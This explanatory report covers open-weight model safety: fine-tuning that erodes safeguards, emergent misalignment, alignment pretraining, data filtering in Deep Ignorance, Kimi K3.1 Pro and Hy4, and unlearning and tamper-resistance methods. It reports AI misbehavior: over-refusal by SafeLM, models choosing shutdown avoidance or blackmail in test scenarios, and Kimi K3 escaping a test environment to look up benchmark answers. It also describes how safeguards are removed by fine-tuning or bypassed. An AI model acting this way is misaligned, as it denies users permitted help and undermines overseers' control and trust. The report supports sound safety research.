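Many well-meaning users fine-tune models for their own work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this could weaken a model's safety even when the new examples were harmless. The experiments used Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of everyday instructions and answers, to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo was hosted, so keeping the weights on a server doesn't prevent the problem if customers can fine-tune the model there.

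Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), one model complied with 83% of the harmful requests in a test after fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples. The rate was still 54% with the 100 examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with the safety training.

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. But when they mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, the rate stayed at about 2%. This is the most encouraging result on accidental damage, because the remedy takes little effort and a well-meaning user has good reason to apply it. Users need the safety examples to do this, so developers would make the remedy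 much easier to use by publishing them with the weights.

The damage can be hard to notice because the model may seem to improve. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took two versions of a Qwen model that Li and colleagues had trained to avoid harmful actions, and trained them further on ordinary questions with the model's own answers. Scores on a graduate-level science test recovered from an earlier drop, but good conduct declined. At the worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the version first trained on documents about its principles had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

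Other researchers try to find the examples that do the damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares how each example would change the weights, since examples about different subjects can push a model in the same direction. The examples it removed included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic told as stories, and plain coding tasks, which few people would have picked out by reading. *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggests that such filtering will reduce the damage rather than prevent it, since even the least harmful examples did a lot of damage. *DataShield* (2026) describes a different family of methods, which either freeze the weights that matter most for safety while the model is being fine-tuned or restore them afterwards. All of these methods depend on the user's cooperation. More people would use them if popular fine-tuning software applied them by default and then tested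 whether the model still refuses what it refused before.

### When narrow training spreads

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also misbehaves in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues showed this with models trained to write insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment with risky financial data on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The model's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting its internal activity toward honesty while it ran lowered the rate to 21–24%.

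Someone could cause this by accident. A company might fine-tune a coding assistant on its own old programs, many of which have security holes, or train a finance model on reckless advice from internet forums. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehavior is broad but more common on some questions than others. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict where the misbehavior would appear, so a developer might be able to warn users about the weak spots in advance.

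Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether their training in good traits made a model more resistant. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had received this training and one that had received no reinforcement learning. The figures are the drops in each model's score, on scales where higher is better.

| Test | Without reinforcement learning | After training in good traits |
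|---|---|---|
| Health answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health answers for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, as intended, but the damage spread much less in the model with the extra training. The researchers caution that the comparison model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. If the result holds up, it matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because their developers can't monitor what users fine-tune them on.

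### Teaching good conduct during pretraining

If later training removes good behavior so easily, developers might do better to teach it earlier. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. They then tested the models on short scenarios that offered a choice between a well-behaved option and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Adding invented articles and stories about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced the rate to 9%. On scenarios that the added documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

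The difference remained after both models had identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Fine-tuning on another 1.86 million harmless conversations barely changed the models' rates. But the added documents didn't protect against emergent misalignment, and choosing between two written options is very different from real work.

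OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on the same documents, after pretraining and before training in reasoning. The effect was smaller but still present on questions like those Tice and colleagues had used. In more realistic conversations and tasks, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did no better overall than one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues got a better result at Anthropic, where documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's later training consisted of tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The benefit of such documents may last better when later training also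 rewards good behavior.

Trained behavior can give way quickly when later training contradicts it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model chooses crews either by following a charter or by maximizing profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of text about following the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored profit cut that to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a user who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

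Minder and colleagues started earlier than either company, inserting short first-person comments, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the documents throughout pretraining. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, their larger model, with 3 billion weights, made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than a model that was given the same comments only near the end. In their smaller model the gap was about 4 points. The models given the comments throughout still did better after the chemistry fine-tuning and even after the researchers suppressed refusals, although every model got worse.

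Refusals did not become similarly durable. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reported that refusals taught during pretraining held up well after fine-tuning on mathematics, but Minder and colleagues found no clear protection after fine-tuning on chemistry. The models and data differed, so both results may be right. SafeLM, the model from the 2025 paper, also seems overcautious. In the later tests it refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice as many as the new models. In one example from *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), SafeLM declined to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, saying that would be inappropriate.

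Developers can also try to shape a model's attitudes by removing training text instead of adding it. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training data, which cut harmful choices from 45% to 31%, a much smaller gain than they got by adding good examples. Doing both was slightly better than adding examples alone, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training. Across several studies, Casper and colleagues likewise see that removing whole fields of science or engineering from the training data creates more durable safeguards than removing toxic text or other material that shapes attitudes. This is probably because a model that understands both fairness and greed needs only a few examples to switch between them, while a model that never learned virology would have to be taught the subject.

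### Users who want different values

Some users have good reasons to want a model's values changed, although the discussion so far has treated losing the developer's training as a failure. For example, the same kind of training that teaches a model to refuse requests can also teach it to censor political topics.

Chinese models show this most clearly. Independent researchers had found that models developed in China refused more of a set of 113 politically sensitive questions than models developed elsewhere. In October 2026 a company called Interpretic AI put these questions to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and another model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. Interpretic then released a modified version, for which the number was 4, though an uncensored answer can still be wrong. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026)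 reported the results and notes that the company didn't identify the judging model or say whether a person had checked any answers.

Another company, Hirundo, found a problem that users would be much less likely to notice. It asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service for different clients, changing only the sentence that named the client. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defense contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Hirundo couldn't tell whether anyone had introduced the difference deliberately, and it tested only one task, which it chose because the gap was clearest there. It too released a modified model, in which the original gaps were no longer statistically significant. Publishing modified models gives both companies an interest in finding faults in the originals. As of November 1, nobody had independently repeated either study.

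Despite those doubts, the Qwen results make it harder to argue that developers should make a model's conduct permanent. A method that stopped criminals from removing refusals could also stop a journalist in Hong Kong from removing censorship, because both are changing what the model will say. The same problem arises in less political cases. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that some trained decisions persist even when a business legitimately instructs the model otherwise, and that fine-tuning sometimes makes this worse.

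Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) want safety training to produce refusals that don't depend on a few fragile parts of the model, don't reduce its general ability, and can be corrected with small, targeted edits. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, they compared three training methods on three open-weight models, and no method achieved all of these goals. Durability and easy correction may be hard to combine, since an edit that corrects a mistaken refusal for one user can remove a justified one for another.

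## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can use it. *Data filtering* removes chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who downloads a filtered model and wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable texts as well as computing power. Filtering works for some biological knowledge in small models. The evidence is weaker for large models and for hacking, which is where two Chinese developers used the method in late 2026.

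### From web text to a filtered model

A developer first has to decide what the model should not know. Leaving out all of biology would be too broad for a model that is supposed to help students and doctors, but leaving out only how to build a biological weapon would be too narrow, because a model could piece together much of the answer from research on how viruses mutate and spread. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) chose a target between the two, covering six topics that included research on dangerous viruses, bioterrorism, and methods for altering viruses in the laboratory.

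The researchers then had to find that material in more than 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that led the project. Running an AI model on every document would have been expensive, so they started with a list of about 6,000 words and phrases that are common in the unwanted papers and rare elsewhere. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

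A small classifier then checked the rest. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labeled documents to distinguish, for example, a paper on making a virus more infectious from a textbook chapter that mentions pathogens. Because it processed less than a tenth of the documents, it used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

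After filtering, the developer trains the model and tests it on the unwanted subject and on other subjects. To measure the filter's effect, the developer also needs a second model trained the same way on unfiltered data. That roughly doubles the cost of training, and companies rarely publish such comparisons. When EleutherAI published its results in 2025, several companies had reported filtering their data for safety, but none had described how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

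### What a filter misses and what it wastes

Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

precision = dangerous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = dangerous documents removed ÷ all dangerous documents

Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 dangerous ones. The figures below are invented.

| Filter | Documents removed | Dangerous ones among them | Precision | Recall | Dangerous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
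|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 80,000 | 950 | 1.2% | 95% | 50 | 79,050 |
| Word list, then classifier | 1,500 | 900 | 60% | 90% | 100 | 600 |

The classifier keeps 78,450 harmless documents that the word list alone would have removed, but it lets through another 50 dangerous ones. It can't catch the 50 that the word list missed, because it only checks documents the word list flagged.

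Low recall makes the model less safe, by an amount that depends on what the missed documents contain. If all 1,000 dangerous documents describe the same technique, the 100 that the filter misses may be enough to teach it. If each describes a different step, the model will probably have gaps. Low precision makes the model less useful to particular people, such as those who ask it about infectious disease. The 79,050 harmless documents it removes are only 8% of the collection, but they could include most of what the model would have learned about that subject.

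If a 600-page medical textbook contains one dangerous page, a developer who filters whole documents has to either remove the book or keep the page. Filtering by token avoids this choice. The training loss is a sum over tokens, so the developer can leave out the terms for the dangerous page and train on the rest of the book as usual. This can improve precision without reducing recall, but the classifier then has to judge individual passages, which takes more computing and more detailed labels.

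### Biological knowledge in small models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their data. One learned from unfiltered text. A "strong" filter used the word list alone and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the richer, more scientific text used at the end. A "weak" filter treated the main text in the same way but added the classifier for the final stage, where it removed only 4.96% because the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

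The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover facts that someone planning a biological attack would need to understand but that are harmless in themselves, so the questions and results are safe to publish. Random guessing among the four possible answers gets about 25% right, but always picking the longest answer gets 46%, so the raw score is a poor measure of knowledge. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't reliably guess from the answers alone. They also prepared a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

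The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the standard test. The filtered models scored close to chance on that test and at chance on the harder version. The weak filter had no noticeable effect on scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading, while the strong filter slightly lowered general knowledge scores. EleutherAI was surprised that removing so much harmless text did so little damage, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

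That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary users, but the tests would not reveal much about the effect on specialists, because a model can do well on high-school and college biology questions and still be much less useful to someone designing a vaccine. The unfiltered model also had limited expertise, since the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the standard test. Their experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from picking up a modest amount of factual knowledge, but not that it would stop a leading model from learning how to plan an experiment or work out why one had failed.

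### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers then tried to undo the filter by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The documents were close to ideal for this because the people who wrote the test questions had drawn on the same papers. The filtered models improved but still knew less than the unfiltered model had known from the start.

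Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In the same experiments, models protected by *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden topic, soon recovered their knowledge, even when they were fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models learned nothing about the missing subject from the same articles. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, whereas it easily could with a model that has only learned to refuse.

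Ten thousand steps may sound like a lot, but they took about 17 hours on two chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost

17 × 2 × $3 = $102

O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more for very little money. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents, which cover chemistry and hacking as well as biology, cost more than $200,000 to produce. They estimate that assembling suitable material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This is the weakest part of their argument, since they didn't test how much material an attacker needs or how good it has to be. A group with trained biologists would also find the material much easier to assemble than a lone amateur would.

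As with other built-in safeguards, only the first person has to do this work if they publish the result. A developer should also protect the documents its filter removed, because someone could use them to train the missing knowledge back into the model. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but kept those documents private.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the dangerous topics, hoping this would be even harder to undo than ignorance. They had another AI model rewrite the scientific papers with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores. The rewritten papers still contained a lot of biology, which may have helped the models guess the right answers.

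### Knowledge from documents and search

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. A filtered model did little better than chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when it was given the relevant one.

This limitation matters more now than it did for the models in the experiment, which could not search for information. Many current models work as agents that search the web, open papers and read files. The owner of an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of documents without changing its weights.

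O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it without a model. In that case the model adds less than its test score suggests. But the argument works best for single facts, such as which mutation appeared in a certain study. A beginner with twenty papers may not understand them or notice that two of them disagree, and a capable model can help with both. Filtering therefore offers the most protection where the useful information is hard to find, or where a person must already know the subject to search for it, and the least where a single search turns up a clear explanation.

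Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models worse at answering the questions even when the prompt included the summary, but fine-tuning could easily remove it. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. None of the models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the summaries, and anyone who has the weights can do both.

### gpt-oss and larger models

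Filtering has also failed in practice. OpenAI reported filtering the training data for its gpt-oss models. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found this filtering ineffective in a paper that also tested how dangerous someone could make the models.

Several things could explain the difference. OpenAI's filter may have missed too much. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may learn a fact from fewer mentions or be better at working out a missing fact from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but they can't tell which ones, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they spent on filtering. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so they have some stake in the view that a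 better filter would have worked.

Without those details, we can't tell from the small experiment what will happen in a large model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter with 95% recall might be good enough for one generation of models and too weak for the next. Larger training collections also contain many more languages, plus images and video. An English word list will miss a dangerous technique described in Chinese, and a text filter won't catch a photographed page or a diagram.

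Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole areas of science or engineering than for niche topics. This is probably because a model can work out much of a narrow topic from what it knows about related ones. But a wider filter also removes more useful knowledge.

### Hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with much of its hacking-related training data removed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 model with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed during that extra training that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training and to security exercises among the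 reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported Moonshot's results for two other models on the same test.

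| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which companies rarely do, but the filter had only a small effect. The extra training raised the score by 47.7 points over Kimi K3 with the filter and would have raised it by 57.2 points without it, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the increase. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter to an attacker who needs one particular exploit, but an attacker who needs any way into a network can try another flaw.

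The effect on attackers is smaller still because they can choose between models. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version, the best open model in the table would have solved 90.5% of the tasks. With only the filtered version available, an attacker can instead use DeepSeek's model, which solved 85.7%. By this measure, Moonshot's filtering lowered the best open model's score by 4.8 points, and the drop would have been larger if DeepSeek had filtered too.

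Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights with more hacking ability than any existing model offers, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that, by the company's account, the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The comparison with existing models is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and it is weak here because those models are closed. A closed model with the same ability runs behind filters and account checks, so an attacker can't use it as freely.

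Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face soon afterward (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, November 5, 2026). Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) have since found, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, that a simple technique raised the share of harmful requests the model helped with from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. That leaves the data removal to limit what an attacker can get, and no independent group appears to have published a test of how well that works. The closest thing to one is a joint evaluation of the older Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

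Nobody seems to have reported trying to train the missing skills back into Kimi K3.1 Pro either. Doing so would probably be easier than restoring biological knowledge to the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot filtered only the later training, so whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security is probably still in the weights. Security exercises are also common, because universities and companies use them for teaching. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, so reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert to grade each attempt.

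The model's size, however, makes it hard to fine-tune. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion weights, and fine-tuning a model that large takes many specialized machines and people who know how to run them. For now, that may protect against amateurs better than the filter does, but it won't stop a state or a well-funded criminal group.

### Defensive data in Hy4

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, announced a similar measure on November 4, 2026. It limited the security data for its new model, Hy4, to defensive material. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company filtered out content on developing exploits, *reverse engineering* (working out how a finished program works without its source code) and *penetration testing* (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its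 weaknesses).

Hy4 still learned to find flaws in software and help fix them. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026, in Ukrainian), Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model raised the risk of hacking and judged that it would not make harmful biological experiments much easier. Tencent gave no comparison like Moonshot's to support these conclusions. At the launch, Tencent (2026) planned to release the weights and a report on its safety tests "in the coming days", so outsiders could not yet test the model on their own copy.

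If Hy4 performs poorly on hacking tests, the filter may not be the reason. The model may just be weaker at programming than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent could settle the question by publishing results for a version trained on the unfiltered data, along with both versions' scores on ordinary programming. It could then fine-tune the filtered version on security exercises and report how quickly the hacking ability returned.

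### Why biology may be easier to separate than hacking

Much of the biological knowledge that worries safety researchers consists of specific facts, such as the effect of a particular change to a virus. Those facts appear in a limited number of scientific papers. A model trained only on general biology can't easily guess them, and it can't run laboratory experiments. If a filter removes most of those papers from the training data, the model has few other ways to learn what they contain.

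Hacking depends more on general skill. Someone who understands how a program manages its memory can often see how to make it fail, and a programmer needs the same understanding to prevent the failure. An agent that can run code can also learn a lot without having read a hacking manual, by trying an attack, reading the error message and trying again. Casper and colleagues name hacking and cyberdefense as an example of abilities so intertwined that filtering may not be able to separate them.

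Moonshot's results fit this explanation. After the company removed the security data from the extra training, the model's score on the exploit test still rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. General programming practice may have caused most of the improvement. The filter may also have missed a lot of security material, which is scattered through programming forums, bug reports and the notes that accompany software updates. Moonshot could distinguish between these explanations by filtering more strictly. If the exploit score fell while the ordinary programming score stayed the same, the first filter had missed too much. If both fell, the skills are probably hard to separate.

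Tencent's distinction between attack and defense has the same problem. To repair a flaw, a model has to find it and understand why it is dangerous, which is also the first part of an attack. Removing the material on exploits may leave the model unable to help with the later part, turning the flaw into a working break-in. An attacker then has to do more of the work, but that extra work will shrink as models get better at general programming.

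The contrast between the two fields is probably smaller than these results suggest, because the tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked small models to recall facts, while Moonshot asked a very large model to carry out a task, with tools and several attempts. A large model that has never read the relevant virology papers might still help a person interpret a failed experiment by reasoning from general biology. If researchers tested filtered models on that kind of work, dangerous knowledge in biology might look harder to separate too.

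### Closed and stolen models

Filtering the training data also helps a company that never plans to publish its weights. A hosted model's filters and monitors sometimes fail. An attacker who gets past them can extract less from a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, even if the company doesn't recognize the attack.

A hosted service can also restore the knowledge for people who need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive documents in a separate database that the model can use only when answering trusted users. A vetted virologist would get answers based on those documents, while an anonymous user would get answers from the filtered model alone. This turns the main limitation of filtering into an advantage, but only while the company controls both the database and the accounts. The company would also have to keep anonymous users from finding the same documents through the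 model's ordinary web search.

If someone steals the weights of a model trained on filtered data, the stolen model still lacks the dangerous knowledge. The restricted database would supply it, so the company should store the database separately and protect it as carefully as the weights. Filtering is one of the few measures a company can take before a theft that still work afterward, though how much it helps depends on who has the weights. A group able to break into a leading AI company may well be able to assemble the missing material and retrain the model, but people who get the weights from a later leak may not be able to.

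Filtering should also limit what competitors can copy through distillation, since distillation can't transfer knowledge the original model lacks. But a competitor can add the missing material from other sources, and it has a commercial reason to do so for hacking, because customers pay for models that are good at security work.

Filtering may also reduce harm from models that pursue aims nobody chose. Constantin recounts that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Businesses generally don't want an agent that can do this, so they have little reason to restore the skills that filtering removes. But filtering only helps if it removes enough of these skills to make escapes less likely, and a score of 81% on an exploit test gives little reassurance that it does.

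### What legitimate users lose

Filtering training data leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that affects everyone who uses that copy. A public health laboratory tracking a new strain of influenza would want much of the same virology that a terrorist would. Refusals, by contrast, can depend on who is asking and why, and a filter on a hosted model can make exceptions for vetted researchers.

Some users can supply the missing knowledge through documents. For example, a laboratory could connect the model to its own collection of papers. This works well for facts, but less well for subjects where the model needs broad background to identify the relevant papers. The laboratory could also fine-tune the model on the missing material, but it would then have to secure a copy with the dangerous knowledge restored.

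The losses could be larger for security work. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyze the malicious code from its 2026 break-in. Investigators rely on reverse engineering for such analysis, and Tencent removed that subject, among others, from Hy4's training. If every open-weight developer did the same, a small organization under attack might get refusals from hosted models and find the open ones incapable of the analysis. Attackers who had saved an older, unfiltered model could still use it.

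Developers can reduce these losses by filtering more precisely and by publishing enough detail about what they removed for users to know where a model is likely to be weak. A model may give confident wrong answers about a subject missing from its training data. A doctor or security engineer who knows about the gap can choose another tool.

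## Training that makes safeguards hard to undo

A developer has to filter the training data before training starts, and may have to train the model again if the filter is bad. *Unlearning* is meant to take less compute. The developer trains a finished model a little more so that it loses a chosen subject, but someone else can usually restore the subject with a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. Researchers have tried three ways to make the removal last. The two with the best results are rebuilding much of the model and planning the removal before training begins.

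### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning needs a *forget set*, which is text on the subject to remove, and a *retain set*, which covers what the model should still know. One simple method trains the model to reduce

loss = −(error on the forget set) + (error on the retain set)

Some unlearning methods update the model so that it gets worse on a "forget set" of text about the subject to be removed but stays good on a "retain set" of other text. Other methods push the model toward random guesses on the forget set or scramble its internal activity when the subject comes up. These methods take little work because the developer needs to label only a tiny amount of text.

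Unlearning methods change how a model behaves on a subject, but the knowledge can stay in the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models with 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical predictions, even on Korean text. Judged by its output, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

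The researchers also had a new model with random weights imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher did. The two imitators had the same teacher and ended up behaving the same way, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean must have come from their starting weights. The experiment gave the same result when the forbidden subject was multiplication and division.

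Larger models have the same problem. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested unlearning on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using the WMDP questions about dangerous biology. An unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity, lowered its score to 25.9%, about the same as guessing. In four of five fine-tuning settings, the score then rose above 60% within 23 to 40 steps. The unmodified model, which started at 48.2%, took 10 to 30 steps in the same settings, so unlearning slowed the attacker only slightly.

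### Training against simulated tampering

A developer who expects people to fine-tune a model can practice against it. In *TAR*, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, choose the weights θ that minimize

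λ₁ · E[safety loss(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · usefulness loss(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. The safety loss is low if the attacked model still can't handle the forbidden subject. The usefulness loss is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to the original model's. The two λ values weight these losses, in a ratio of 4 to 1 for biology and hacking.

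TAR starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. In the *inner loop*, the training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps. In the *outer loop*, it measures how well the attacked copy handles the forbidden subject and calculates a weight change that would make the copy do worse. It applies that change to the original weights, together with a correction that preserves useful abilities, and discards the copy. The outer loop ran 750 times. Tracing exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, which in effect assumes that a change that would hinder the attacked copy will also work on the original.

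For the safety loss, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token. By the end of training, this worked throughout the 64-step attacks. A more obvious choice, making the copy as wrong as possible, produced models whose errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but soon came back down, so the attacker only had to continue.

They then tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another model with 8 billion weights, against 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table gives average scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing gets 25%, and on a general knowledge test that leaves out related subjects.

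| Subject removed | Original model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted attacks much better than RMU, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few companies would accept that in a product. The averages also make the defense look stronger than it was, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Six of the 26 biology attacks raised the score above 50%, and the best reached 68%, almost as high as the original model's score. TAR was weakest against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training.

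The claims for TAR have become more modest. In the abstract of the first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues said that the safeguards survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and they tested up to 5,000. In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they reduced the claim to hundreds of steps, and their attacks normally ran for 500.

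Outside researchers had meanwhile tested the earlier claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), rerunning attacks from the first version with the TAR team's own model and code. Repeating an attack with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples, sometimes defeated the defense. Small changes to the training software, the attack's settings or the format of the test questions could also make the defense look much weaker. The original tests had covered too few of the things an attacker might try, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

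In the later tests by Rosati and colleagues, the TAR model scored above 60% on the biology questions after 66 to 126 steps in four of five settings. In the fifth, it stayed below that score for all 510 steps. TAR did slow the attacks down, since those in the first four settings needed roughly three to seven times as many steps as they did on the unmodified model. Rosati had also led work on a rival defense, RepNoise, which did worse than TAR in the same four settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of general ability than the TAR team had found. The TAR model scored about 18% on a difficult test where the original model scored about 45%.

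TAR's history is typical of the field. According to a survey by Casper and colleagues, developers of such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples, but in other researchers' tests the best methods withstood several hundred steps. Dan Hendrycks, a senior researcher on TAR, is also an author of the survey.

### Distilling into a fresh model

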